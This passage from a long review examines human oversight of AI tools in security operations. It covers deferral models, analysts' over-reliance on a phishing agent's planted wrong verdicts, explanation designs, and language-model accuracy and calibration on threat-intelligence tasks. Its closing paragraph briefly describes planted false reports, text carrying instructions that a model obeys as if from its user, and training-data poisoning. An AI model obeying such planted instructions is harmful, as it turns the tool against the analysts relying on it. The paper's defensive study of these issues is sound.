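The researchers simulated 12 weeks of work on two public sets of network data, with about 400 alerts an hour. On UNSW-NB15, accuracy for critical alerts rose from 84% with the classifiers alone to 98%. On CICIDS2017, it rose from 62% to 100%, but the 100% covers only the 348 critical alerts (63%) that the deferral step processed. The analyst had no time left for the other 205, so they kept the classifiers' priorities. Across all 553, accuracy would be about 86%.

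The analyst was also simulated, by a program that read the correct answer from the dataset and so never made a mistake. Its simulated reviews lasted between one minute and four and a half. The real analysts tested by Moosmann and colleagues had about five minutes per case and got 83% of verdicts right. Jalalvand and colleagues acknowledge the difference and explain that the system needs too many answers to collect them from working analysts. They also point out that the system stores each answer and applies it to later matching alerts, with no way to revise it. A single mistake by a tired analyst could therefore cause the same kind of alert to be misclassified for months.

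Other work tries to model human reviewers more realistically. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) limits how many cases each person can review and tests the method on fraud alerts. But an earlier model chooses which transactions people review, so the deferral rule can't catch fraud that the earlier model missed. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, observe that most methods treat a person's reliability as fixed. Their system uses the person's recent results to predict when fatigue will make them less accurate. This suits work with quick feedback better than triage, where the result of a decision may not be known for months.

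### How much to review

Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, model three AI-assisted detectors and a human reviewer, and conclude that more review might do harm if analysts make mistakes. When the analyst reviews 100% of alerts instead of 12%, the false-alarm rate falls from 0.126 to 0.007, but detection also falls, from 0.971 to 0.885.

The arithmetic is short. Before any review, the detectors flag 98.4% of attacks and 14.3% of harmless events. The analyst confirms 90% of the real attacks she reviews and wrongly confirms 5% of the harmless events. If she reviews a share *s* of the alerts, chosen at random, then

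detection = 0.984 × [0.90*s* + (1 − *s*)]

false alarms = 0.143 × [0.05*s* + (1 − *s*)].

Setting *s* to 0.12 and then to 1 reproduces the published figures, apart from rounding differences. The term (1 − *s*) is the share of alerts nobody reviews, and it explains the whole result. Aljumaily and colleagues assume that the system acts on all of these alerts automatically and always succeeds. The analyst can only cancel actions, so each of her mistakes lowers detection and she cannot raise it.

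In many SOCs, unreviewed alerts just stay in the queue. The term for automatic action then disappears, and detection is 0.984 × 0.90*s*, where *s* is the share of alerts the analyst reviews. Detection rises from about 11% when she reviews 12% of alerts to 89% when she reviews them all, which reverses the conclusion. More generally, if automatic action stops a share *k* of the attacks it responds to, more review improves detection whenever *k* is below the analyst's 90%. The paper lists the reliability of automatic action among its limitations, but that reliability determines whether more review improves detection.

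In this model, a careless reviewer can also score well on detection. An analyst who approved every alert without reading it would confirm 100% of the attacks, and detection would return to 98.4%. Her failure to check anything would show up only in the false-alarm rate.

Detection alone is a poor basis for choosing how much to review. The simulation assumes that 2% of events are attacks, so 10,000 events include 200 attacks and 9,800 harmless events:

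| | 12% reviewed | 100% reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed | 6 | 23 |
| Harmless events acted on | 1,235 | 69 |

Full review misses 17 more attacks but avoids nearly 1,170 wrongful actions. At the illustrative costs used earlier, the extra misses cost about 860,000 and the extra reviews about 70,000, while avoiding the wrongful actions saves about 2.3 million. Full review is clearly cheaper overall, and would remain so until a missed attack cost roughly 65 times as much as a wrong block. This agrees with the cost rule, since about 12% of the alerts in the model are real attacks, well within the range where a careful analyst is worth having.

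Aljumaily and colleagues' equations don't support their further claim that the best amount of review lies somewhere between none and all. Both equations are linear, so each additional review has the same effect as the one before, and if the first is worth doing, so is the last. A best point in the middle requires a nonlinear effect. Fatigue would produce one if the analyst's accuracy fell as her workload grew. Sorting the alerts would too, because she could then review the uncertain ones and leave the clearest cases at either end to the tool.

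Sorting has its own weakness if attackers learn how it works. The cost rule takes *p* as given, but an attacker who knows that nobody reads alerts below 0.3% can try to keep his activity's score below that threshold. Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, assume an attacker who knows both the detection system and the rule for ranking its alerts, and who chooses the best attack against them. Their defender uses a partly random policy so that the attacker can't be sure which alerts someone will investigate. A SOC could serve the same purpose by investigating a daily random sample of low-scoring alerts.

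## Controlled experiments on analysts who see a machine's verdict

The cost calculations assumed that the deferential analyst missed half of all threats. To measure the actual figure, researchers have to show analysts some verdicts that the researchers know are wrong, then compare the results with those of analysts who see no verdicts. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) did this with phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving away a password or opening a malicious file. Bono works for Microsoft and was testing its AI agent for sorting suspicious emails that employees report.

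### The phishing trial

Bono recruited 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft and assigned them at random to three groups:

- The control group (52 people) saw emails in random order and no mention of AI.
- The "aware" group (56) saw the agent's verdict on each email and could open a short explanation. The emails that the agent considered malicious came first.
- The "blind" group (59) had the same order as the aware group, but nobody told them about the agent or showed them its verdicts.

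Each analyst marked 25 emails as malicious or not malicious, using screenshots, the message text, a list of links and any attachments. They could not go back and change an answer. Bono based their pay on speed and accuracy, with four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one.

He drew the emails from 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, of which 11 were malicious. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so he had to plant mistakes. To make a false negative, he changed the verdict on a malicious email to "not malicious" and attached an explanation that fitted a harmless one. For example, he gave a message impersonating Microsoft 365 the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 email.

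Every queue contained two planted mistakes, a missed attack and a false alarm. Five of the 25 emails were attacks, and the agent flagged five emails, four of them correctly, so its precision and recall were both 80%. According to Bono, this is close to what Microsoft measures on large samples. He told the aware group that "malicious" verdicts were right about 80% of the time and "not malicious" verdicts about 95%.

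### Where the productivity gain comes from

Bono's main result is an estimate that analysts with the agent would find up to 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as the control group. It assumes that the agent closes every email it classifies as harmless and the analyst reads only the rest, which is how the product works. Nobody in the trial worked this way. The aware group read all 25 emails, and Bono used their results on the flagged ones to calculate how productive they would have been if they had read only those.

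Most of the gain comes from the shorter queue. In the original sample, 11.8% of emails were malicious, so an analyst reading them in random order would open eight or nine for every attack. If the agent never made a mistake, every email left in the queue would be an attack. The third column below shows the increase in the concentration of attacks, calculated as the agent's precision divided by the share of malicious emails.

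| Malicious emails | Agent's precision | Concentration of attacks in the queue | Attacks found per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.8% | 100% | 8.5 times as high | 6.5 times as many |
| 11.8% | 80% | 6.8 times | 5.0 times |
| 20% | 100% | 5.0 times | 4.0 times |
| 20% | 80% | 4.0 times | 3.1 times |

The last column is lower than the third mainly because the aware group spent longer on malicious emails. Bono attributes 78–87% of the gain to the shorter queue and the rest to the verdicts and explanations. His highest figure also assumes a perfect agent, although he reports that Microsoft's own measurements are close to 80%.

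"Attacks found per minute" is a poor measure of protection because Bono's formula for it includes the agent's precision but not its recall. An agent that flagged only the most obvious tenth of attacks, with no false alarms, could score as well as one that flagged every attack.

Bono reports recall separately. With the agent at 80% and the emails it marked "harmless" closed unread, analysts and agent together found 70% of attacks, compared with 79% for the control group. After he adjusted for experience, the difference was 4 percentage points and could easily be due to chance. He concludes that the productivity gain does not reduce protection. But he had set out to test whether recall would stay within a narrow band, such as 3 points, and these results can't establish that it did.

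### When the verdict is wrong

The aware group's answers on all 25 emails show how the verdicts affected its judgement. The control group saw no verdicts, so its results show how hard the same kinds of email were to judge without help.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Analysts' mistake | Aware group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Malicious (right) | Missed the attack | 12% | 18% |
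| Attack | Not malicious (wrong) | Missed the attack | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless | Not malicious (right) | Raised a false alarm | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless | Malicious (wrong) | Raised a false alarm | 54% | 48% |

The second row is probably the best measurement yet of over-reliance among security analysts. The analysts knew the agent's error rate and earned the most for finding attacks, yet they missed nearly three times as many when its verdict was wrong. Each analyst saw only one such email, so the percentages represent about 25 people in one group and 9 in the other. The true difference could plausibly be about 12 to 46 percentage points.

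Wrong "malicious" verdicts made no significant difference, an asymmetry like the one Liu and Gao found in AI models. Bono takes this as evidence that analysts don't accept "malicious" verdicts without question. He may be right, but the margin of error is nearly 20 points either way, so the trial could have missed a moderate effect.

These figures can replace the invented ones in the earlier formula for the two-step procedure. If an algorithm misses 20% of attacks, analysts who see its verdicts miss

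0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 46% ≈ 19%.

The control group, which had no AI, missed about 18% of attacks. Showing verdicts greatly reduced false alarms but did not reduce missed attacks. On these numbers, it would reduce them only if the agent itself missed fewer than about 17% of attacks. Even that estimate depends on the difference between 12% and 18% in the first row, which could be due to chance.

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* reports a similar pattern among professional fraud analysts in a 2022 experiment. Analysts who saw a model's score decided almost 30 seconds faster, and their accuracy rose by 6 points. Nearly all of the improvement came from rejecting fewer legitimate payments, and they caught no more fraud. The share of decisions they felt sure about rose from 12% to 24%.

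The verdict may not explain the whole difference in Bono's trial. The aware group saw the planted false negative somewhere among the last 20 emails, where it was the only attack, while the control group had five attacks scattered through the queue. An analyst who has just read a dozen harmless emails may become careless with or without AI. The blind group saw the emails in the same order as the aware group but without verdicts, so its results on these emails would help separate the two explanations, but Bono does not report them.

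The order of the emails also complicates Bono's finding that the aware group spent 53% more time on malicious emails, which he attributes to better use of their attention. The group saw most of those emails first, when they were still getting used to the task. The times are also mislabelled. Bono gives the group's averages as 2.8 seconds for a malicious email, 1.8 for a harmless one and 50.5 for all emails together, but an overall average can't be higher than both of the others. The numbers would fit if the first two were minutes per email and the third was minutes for the whole queue, but only the percentages are safe to use.

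### A thousand reported emails

Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, 120 of them malicious, and the agent's precision and recall are both 80%. It flags 120 emails, of which 96 are attacks. It marks the other 880 as not malicious, including 24 attacks. The SOC can treat those 880 in three ways:

| What happens to the 880 | Attacks that pass | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| The agent closes them unread | 24 | 0 |
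| Analysts read them and see the verdict | 11 | 120 |
| Analysts read them with the verdict hidden | 4 | 300 |

Bono recommends the first option, arguing that reviewing these emails adds little protection "because analysts are likely to agree with the agent anyway". But analysts in the aware group rejected 54% of the wrong "not malicious" verdicts, which would stop 13 of the 24 attacks in this example. If analysts agree because they see the verdict, a SOC can also hide it.

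His recommendation could still be right, depending on how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm. Leaving aside reading time, review with the verdict visible stops 13 attacks and causes 120 false alarms, so it is better than closing the emails unread if a missed attack is more than about 9 times as bad as a false alarm. Hiding the verdict stops another 7 attacks and adds 180 false alarms, which is worthwhile if a missed attack is more than about 26 times as bad. In the trial's scoring, a missed attack counted 4 times as much as a false alarm, so by that scoring closing the emails unread is the best option.

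A realistic ratio is hard to choose. A false alarm may only lose somebody a newsletter, while a missed phishing email can let an attacker into the network. But many missed emails will do no harm. The employee who reported the email also already suspects it, though colleagues who received the same message may not.

All these numbers are extrapolated from a short test. Only one in 37 of the 880 emails is an attack, compared with one in five in the control group's queue, so analysts reading them for weeks would probably become less attentive and let more than four attacks through. Bono also created his false negatives by reversing verdicts that the agent had got right, and emails that really deceive the agent may be harder for people too. Nobody knows how months of experience with the agent would affect analysts' trust.

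By the same figures, having analysts review the 120 flagged emails may not be worthwhile. Analysts who see the verdicts would wrongly reject about 12 of the 96 correct ones and correct about 11 of the 24 wrong ones. They would let 12 attacks through to avoid 11 false alarms, so automatic quarantine would do at least as well if a missed attack is at least as harmful as a false alarm. The samples are small, but the result agrees with the cost rule. In the earlier example, the range where review was worthwhile included the 2.7% chance that an unflagged email is malicious, but was well below the 80% chance for a flagged one. A SOC that has people check only what the agent flags may therefore be using them where they help least.

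### Hiding or delaying the verdict

The main drawback of hiding the verdict is the 300 false alarms. A SOC could reduce these with a second reading. The first analysts would mark about 320 of the 880 emails as malicious, 20 of them correctly. A second analyst, also without the verdict, would then read only those 320. If her error rates were the same and her mistakes were unrelated to theirs, about 7 or 8 attacks would get through and about 105 false alarms would remain. Both numbers are lower than with the verdict visible, but this would take 320 extra readings.

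In practice, the second reading would help less than this, because some emails mislead most people. The control group wrongly flagged the harmless emails that Bono used for his planted "malicious" verdicts 48% of the time, compared with 35% for the other harmless ones.

Hiding the verdict on only a sample of emails would take less work. If analysts read 88 of the 880 emails, they would probably see two or three of the missed attacks. The SOC could mix some flagged emails into the sample, also without verdicts, so that they can't assume every email is harmless.

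Another possibility is to delay the verdict until the analyst has recorded her own. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) describes an experiment on this kind of "cognitive forcing", which makes people think about a problem before they accept advice. Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance more than explaining the advice did. But how well people performed with a system did not match how much they trusted and liked it. The method also mainly helped people who enjoy demanding thinking.

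Other evidence is mixed on whether people predict better when they first record a provisional answer. *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of medical imaging, cites one experiment that found a slight improvement and another that found no difference. It also notes that cognitive forcing takes extra time.

No published experiment appears to have asked security analysts to decide before seeing a machine's verdict. The control group in the phishing trial never saw the verdicts, so its results can't show whether analysts would keep their own answer after learning that the agent disagreed. In the example, an analyst who read all 880 emails would disagree with the agent about 320 times and be wrong 300 times. With feedback, she might soon learn to defer to the agent, even though the other 20 emails are attacks that it missed.

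A tool can also help without giving a verdict. *ContextBuddy* (2025) describes one that learns from analysts' past investigations and suggests which further information to examine, such as the contents of the network traffic. Simulated analysts classified intrusions more accurately with these suggestions, though in about 15 cases they changed a correct answer to a wrong one. People also tried the tool, but they were not security experts.

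### Explanations

Many of the SOC staff Thurner and colleagues interviewed wanted a model to show its reasoning. In Bono's trial, the aware group could read the agent's reasoning in a separate file, but he does not report how many opened it, so the trial can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the verdict.

Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared four kinds of explanation. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each kind:

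| Explanation | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Reported workload (0–100) | Decisions changed after reading it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 12% |
| Two or three sentences of reasoning | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 18% |
| What would have changed the verdict | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 19% |
| Confidence display with optional reasoning | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 23% |

The third kind of explanation, the "what if" view, showed participants, for example, that the tool would have given an alert lower priority if the address had not been on a list of known threats. Participants could sometimes move a slider to test this. They found this view the most tiring, but it gave them something to check. They read the short written reasoning fastest, and novices sometimes accepted it uncritically. Rajhans recommends written reasoning as the main explanation for junior analysts,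 with the "what if" view as the next step, although her results seem to favour starting with "what if".

Rajhans, who works for the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, did not include a group without explanations, so her study can't show that any of the four explanations was better than none. She also does not report separate results for wrong recommendations. Her "trust calibration" score comes from a questionnaire on how much people trusted the tool, and higher trust is an improvement only if the tool deserves it. Participants had about 20 seconds per alert, which is too little for a real investigation.

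In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted incomes and reoffending with the help of an AI model. Adding a language model's written analysis did not significantly change their accuracy or their over-reliance, whether they saw the analysis all at once or in steps.

### Can analysts give their own reasons?

A written reason would be weak evidence that an analyst has checked a verdict. In the exercise by Moosmann and colleagues, the 12 analysts were right in 83% of cases, but they were both right and able to give a technically accurate reason in only 31%.

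The gap depended heavily on the case. All 12 analysts recognised a scheduled vulnerability scan as harmless, and eight could explain why, because the equipment database identified the scanner. Eleven recognised some developers' traffic as harmless, but only one gave a valid reason. Some said it had just felt normal. In the two cases with real threats, the analysts gave a wrong answer or none in 5 of 24 decisions (21%). That is close to the miss rate in Bono's control group, though the tasks were very different.

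The three best analysts compared several fields in the logs, checked them against the equipment database and looked for related events. One of the weakest finished in 18 of the 30 minutes, was highly confident and did not open the details. This analyst's reason for one verdict was "action was prevented, it is OK".

Analysts who recognise normal traffic but cannot explain why it is normal are also poorly placed to challenge a tool. If the tool classifies the developers' traffic as an attack and gives a fluent explanation, such an analyst can respond only with a feeling that it is wrong. Moosmann and colleagues recommend regular practice in explaining decisions.

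They also searched for earlier studies and found only one that had asked practising SOC analysts to justify their triage decisions. Its four participants chose from prepared answers.

### Trials without planted errors

Several other trials show that AI can help security staff, but they don't measure what happens when the AI is wrong. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry association, ran one with Dropzone AI, which sells the tool being tested. The two organizations randomly assigned 148 participants to investigate two alerts with either the tool or ordinary security software. Dropzone is a corporate member of the association, which says the company had no influence on the content of the research.

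| | First alert (cloud storage) | Second alert (failed logins) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct conclusion with AI | 97% | 85% |
| Correct conclusion without AI | 68% | 63% |
| Time saved with AI | 45% | 61% |

Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) also reports that investigations of the second alert were less complete than those of the first, by 29% without AI and 16% with it. The Alliance attributes the drop to fatigue. But participants had finished only one investigation before the second alert, and the two alerts were of different kinds, so the second may have been harder to investigate fully.

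The gain in accuracy is impressive, but two alerts are too few to show how often the tool errs. The published results also don't show whether the participants who got the second alert wrong had followed the tool or overruled it.

Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* notes that the groups with and without AI were about equally confident. Since the group without AI was wrong much more often, this is better read as evidence that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy than as a sign that the AI users were not over-relying on the tool, which is how the article treats it. The Cloud Security Alliance also reports that 94% of the AI users came away with a more positive view of AI, which may not help supervision. In an experiment with 2,784 people described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), those who viewed AI more favourably were less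 likely to correct its mistakes, and so were people for whom a correction took extra effort.

Microsoft's earlier trials have the same gap. Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security*, tested an AI assistant with 147 security professionals. Those with the assistant scored 7% higher on questions about an attack and worked 23% faster at the same accuracy. They were no more accurate than those without it on questions about how to respond to the attack. Their written summaries contained more of the key facts, 7.0 out of 15 against 4.7, but the AI model that graded the summaries had no instruction to look for unsupported claims, so invented details would not have lowered the score.

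The researchers also tested 149 novices. Those with the assistant estimated that it had saved them 38 minutes, but those without it took only 5 minutes longer, partly because many gave up. The novices with the assistant also felt somewhat more in control of the task, though this difference could be due to chance. Feeling in control is weak evidence that people can supervise a tool when nobody has tested whether they notice its mistakes.

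*Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (Bono, Cheng and Lozano, 2025) tested another Microsoft agent with 162 administrators who set the rules for logging in to company systems. Administrators who used the agent were 48% more accurate and took 43% less time. On the hardest task, finding missing protections, a combined score for precision and recall tripled but reached only 0.46 out of 1. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure over-reliance, so they can't say how many of the remaining mistakes came from the agent.

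Thurner and colleagues propose an experiment that would fill much of this gap. Junior and senior analysts would triage alerts under time pressure, with and without a language model, while the researchers varied the reasoning, sources and confidence scores it displayed. The trial would have to be large. If a better explanation reduced misses after a wrong "harmless" verdict from 46% to 30%, and each analyst saw one planted error, the researchers would need about 140 analysts per group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Bono had 167 across three groups. Planting more errors per analyst would reduce the number of analysts needed, but participants might then notice that the tool was unreliable and check it more carefully than they would at work.

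## Tests of algorithms on threat intelligence tasks

In Bono's trial, analysts missed nearly half of the attacks that an agent had wrongly marked as harmless. The damage in practice depends on how often a tool is wrong and whether it expresses doubt when it is. Researchers can measure both by comparing a model's answers with ones experts have already worked out. The newest results suggest that language models can do much of the reading and sorting in threat intelligence, but that their stated confidence is a poor guide to which answers need checking.

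### A first test on full-length reports

Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, objected that earlier researchers had tested models on unrealistically short texts. Those researchers reported precision of 83–89% on inputs of about 20 to 106 words, but real threat reports are thousands of words long. Mezzi and colleagues used a public collection of 350 reports, averaging about 3,000 words, on attack campaigns between 2008 and 2020. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 extract the attacker's name, the start date, the vulnerabilities exploited and how the attacker gained access.

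Without examples to learn from, the models found 87–90% of the exploited vulnerabilities (recall), and 67–72% of those they named were correct (precision). Long reports are harder because they also mention other groups and older attacks, which a model can mistake for part of the campaign. Fine-tuning, or training a model further on examples of the task, often made the results worse. Gemini's recall for vulnerabilities fell from 90% to 63%. However, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.71 to 0.87 for identifying how attackers got in.

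To test consistency, the researchers ran each task ten times on the same input. For extraction, the uncertainty range around average precision and recall was at most 2 percentage points wide. They treat this as a problem, but it seems small to me. The measure could also miss the inconsistency that matters to an analyst. If a model gets report A right and report B wrong on Monday, and the reverse on Tuesday, its average stays the same, but the analyst patches a different flaw each day.

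### Extracting facts

Qian (2026), in *From Unreliable to Usable*, ran newer models on the same collection. The two cheaper ones, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, had these results on the 93 reports set aside for testing:

| Item extracted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker groups | 28–34% | 96–98% |
| Vulnerabilities | 6–7% | 86–88% |
| Attack techniques | 17–30% | 81% |

The more expensive GPT-6.1-Sol did no better on vulnerabilities, with 6% precision and 90% recall. Qian scored the models more strictly, so these figures don't show that models have got worse since 2025. He counted every item a model extracted, while the answer key listed only the main ones. GLM-5.3-Flash extracted about 15 vulnerabilities per report, but the key never listed more than two.

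Qian then had other language models judge a sample of 360 extracted items, and weighted the results to represent everything the two cheaper models had extracted. About 66% were background, such as a flaw from an earlier attack. Another 20% were relevant but missing from the answer key, and 10% were both relevant and in the key. Only about 1% had no support in the report. Only 30% of what the models extracted therefore belonged to the campaign, even counting the relevant items missing from the key.

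Invented facts are therefore a much smaller problem here than real facts in the wrong place. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) similarly attributes failures more to fragmented and fast-changing evidence than to hallucination. In the gateway example, a tool might read a post that compares the new flaw with last year's flaw in a rival product, extract both, and alert every customer who owns the rival product. An analyst could correct this in seconds if the tool showed her the right sentence. But under a strict matching rule, the evidence models cited matched the report in only 24–40% of Qian's cases, partly because models used a technique's standard name where the report described it in ordinary words.

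Models make the opposite kind of mistake when they work from raw evidence. Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues (2026), in *A SoK for SoCs*, ran malware in a sandbox, an isolated system that records what a program does. They gave three models the resulting logs and asked for indicators, meaning traces such as files and network addresses that could help others detect the malware. The models also had to name the attacker's techniques in the vocabulary of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts for 45 logs:

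| Method | Indicators: precision | Indicators: recall | Techniques: precision | Techniques: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 41% | 100% | 19% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78% | 25% | 59% | 89% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71% | 25% | 66% | 79% |
| GLM 5.2 | 51% | 31% | 72% | 73% |

An average log contained about 33 indicators, and Claude Opus 4.8 found eight of them. The models tended to pick things that looked malicious and overlook ordinary-looking files that the malware had changed. Vasan and colleagues care more about precision than recall because other organisations will block whatever a team shares, while a missed indicator loses those organisations one chance of detection. That priority is reasonable for a shared blocklist but a poor basis for deciding that a computer is clean.

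An analyst who reviews the model's list would not see the 25 indicators missing from it. The fixed rule, which selected everything the malware had created or modified, missed none but added 2,115 false ones across the 45 logs. A designer who needs a complete list could use the rule to select candidates and the model only to rank them.

### Mapping behaviour to standard categories

The models did much better at naming techniques than the fixed rules, which looked for particular patterns in event logs. All three models had F1 scores of 0.71 or 0.72, but Claude Opus 4.8 found the most techniques and made the most unsupported claims, while GLM 5.2 found the fewest and made the fewest unsupported claims. A team that has time to check a draft might prefer Claude, and one that shares results quickly might prefer GLM.

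When the models named the right general technique from the catalogue, they usually also named the right specific version. They were less reliable at determining whether a log contained enough evidence. For ten techniques, every model both missed real cases and reported false ones. An analyst can check a reported technique fairly easily if the tool links it to the supporting events, so a model can reasonably draft these reports for an analyst to review.

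Older models did much worse on published articles. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on work that Microsoft's threat intelligence analysts had already done. GPT-4o reached 28% precision and 23% recall for techniques. The gap between these scores and the newer results can't be attributed to better models alone, because the two studies used different kinds of evidence.

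### Relevance and credibility

Chen and colleagues also had models decide which of 488 articles deserved further analysis. Given a short description of each article, GPT-4o had 99% recall and 36% precision. The published rates imply that 99 articles were relevant and GPT-4o accepted 273, including 98 of the relevant ones. Analysts using it as a filter would have 44% fewer articles to read and miss one relevant article. Given the full text instead, GPT-4o missed none but accepted 326.

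The researchers present the low precision as a weakness, but I think the high recall matters more for a first filter, since a missed article is harder to notice than an irrelevant one. Judging relevance is therefore one of the better tasks to delegate, as long as somebody checks a sample of the rejected articles. However, the test covered only whether an article contained useful information about a threat, not whether a particular ministry owned the affected gateway.

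None of these tests required a model to judge whether a report was true. Alevizos and Dekker recommend tracing where information came from as well as comparing sources, but they present a design without measurements. So there is little basis for delegating the first credibility rating in Riebe and colleagues' proposed two-step procedure to an algorithm, even though language models are now much better at reading the posts.

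### Severity and priority

*Benchmarking LLMs for Threat Level Determination* (Wang, Kurfalı and Iacovazzi, 2026) tested eight models on entries from MISP, a platform that organisations use to share threat information. The models rated each threat as low, medium or high, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of the experts who had posted the entries. The models did poorly without training on the task. After fine-tuning, their F1 scores were between 0.40 and 0.58, which Wang and colleagues consider too low for practical use.

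Experts rated about 68% of the 486 test entries "low", so a program that always answered "low" would be right about that often and still miss every serious threat. The experts' ratings are also an imperfect standard because they came from different organisations, and one team may rate a threat as medium that another would treat as an emergency.

In Chen and colleagues' test, models gave the same priority as Microsoft's analysts for 55–60% of articles. The analysts used a table that set priority by type of threat and target. For example, a phishing campaign against several countries had the highest priority. Following such a table should be easier than making an open judgement, so this agreement is not impressive. Newer models may well do better than the older ones tested. But even a model that applied the table perfectly would be using Microsoft's priorities, and a hospital with one exposed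 gateway needs different priorities.

### Attribution

Attribution means working out who carried out an attack. Most available tests measure an easier task, which is finding the attacker's name in a report that already attributes the attack. In Mezzi and colleagues' test, the three models did this correctly 87–89% of the time without examples. A tool that does this well can file reports under the group they name, but its output adds no evidence that the attribution is correct.

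Mezzi and colleagues also gave models the name and a description of a group and asked for other facts about it, which the models had to recall from training. The models named the right country for 70–78% of groups but found at most 17% of the vulnerabilities that the groups had exploited. An analyst who uses a chatbot to look up a suspected attacker could easily pick up a false lead.

Models also describe attackers less well than attacks. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade written profiles from 1 to 5, using criteria they had developed with security experts. GPT-4o's own profiles scored 1.5 for accuracy on the attacker and 3.5 on how the attack worked, and the other three models showed a smaller gap in the same direction. A wrong attribution can mislead a team about what the attacker wants and will do next, and it may be impossible to disprove. I would leave attribution to people and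 use models to collect the evidence for and against each suspect.

### Removing a victim's details

Before a team shares a report, it has to remove details that identify the victim. Vasan and colleagues inserted 92 such details into four reports and gave the models two instructions. When told to put privacy first, the models missed at most three details, but GPT-5.5 also removed 50 items that identified nobody. GPT-5.5 missed ten details when told to keep the report useful.

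One line in the instructions therefore determined whether the tool leaked information or damaged the report. Whoever writes that line sets the organisation's sharing policy. Analysts who check the tool's work should at least be able to read that instruction.

### When a model is unsure

An analyst who can't check every answer needs to know which ones to check. A model's confidence helps if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the model is right. For example, nine in ten of the answers a model gives with 90% confidence should be correct.

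Researchers often measure this with the expected calibration error. They group answers by confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

calibration error = sum of (group's share of answers × |accuracy − confidence|).

If a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 60 are right, its calibration error is 0.30. A perfectly calibrated model has an error of zero.

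Deferral rules depend on a tool's probability estimates. Suppose a tool closes 1,000 alerts because it gives each a 0.1% chance of being an attack. If the tool is calibrated, about one of those alerts was a real attack, but if the true chance is 2%, about 20 were, and the analyst sees the same screen in both cases.

A useful score has to be well calibrated and also rank real attacks above harmless events. At the US supercomputing centre, about 0.01% of alerts were connected to a successful attack, so a tool that gave every alert a score of 0.01% would be almost perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help analysts choose which alerts to read.

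Mezzi and colleagues calculated GPT-4o's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the words in its answers. When the prompt contained no examples, the model's calibration error was between 0.13 and 0.28, depending on the type of fact. Fine-tuning raised the error for campaigns from 0.25 to 0.48.

Qian asked the newer models to state their confidence as a number instead. The two cheaper models usually gave 80 or more out of 100, although only 5–32% of their answers counted as correct. Their calibration errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.94, and GPT-6.1-Sol's from 0.63 to 0.94. The strict answer key explains some of this overconfidence, but the models were still overconfident under more generous labels.

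Qian got better results by running each extraction five times and using the share of runs in which an item appeared as its confidence score. For vulnerabilities, this reduced the calibration error to between 0.16 and 0.21. He estimates that an analyst who checked only the top 20% of extracted vulnerabilities, ranked by this score, would find 96% of the correct ones.

The same ranking failed at the top of the list for attacker groups, where 11 of the first 13 items were wrong. Well-known groups presumably appear in many reports as background, so a model extracts them every time. Qian also found that a confidence threshold chosen on one collection of reports did not work reliably on another. A team would have to test the scores on its own material, separately for each kind of fact, and test them again when its sources change.

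In the sandbox test, the models missed about 70–75% of the indicators. A rule that sends low-confidence answers to an analyst would have sent none of these, because a model gives confidence scores only for the items it reports.

### Experts and models correcting each other

In reciprocal human-machine learning, experts correct a model and also learn from what it finds. The Threat Research Agent that Chen and colleagues describe works partly this way. It searches for more material on an incident, checks technical details against outside databases and drafts a report with its sources. Microsoft's analysts correct the draft, and the system uses their corrections to improve later drafts.

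The measured gains are modest. For o3-mini, the system raised precision in naming techniques from 35% to 42%, while recall fell from 18% to 16%. The paper's text gives the gain in precision for indicators as 26 percentage points, but its results table shows 2 to 5 points. The quality of written attacker profiles improved more. The researchers did not separate the effect of the analysts' corrections from that of the databases.

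There is less evidence that the analysts learned anything. One expert had read several articles and missed that many MikroTik devices had shipped with an administrator account and a blank password, which attackers had exploited. The expert praised the system's output for including this. The output corrected a person in this case, but the study did not measure whether analysts became more accurate over time, and they could also learn a model's mistakes.

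### Planted reports and misleading text

Attackers can cause errors on purpose. They can publish false reports in the open sources that a tool collects, or put misleading text in an email, file or log that it will process. This text may include instructions that the model follows as if they came from its user. Attackers can also poison a model by corrupting its training examples so that it keeps making the same mistake.

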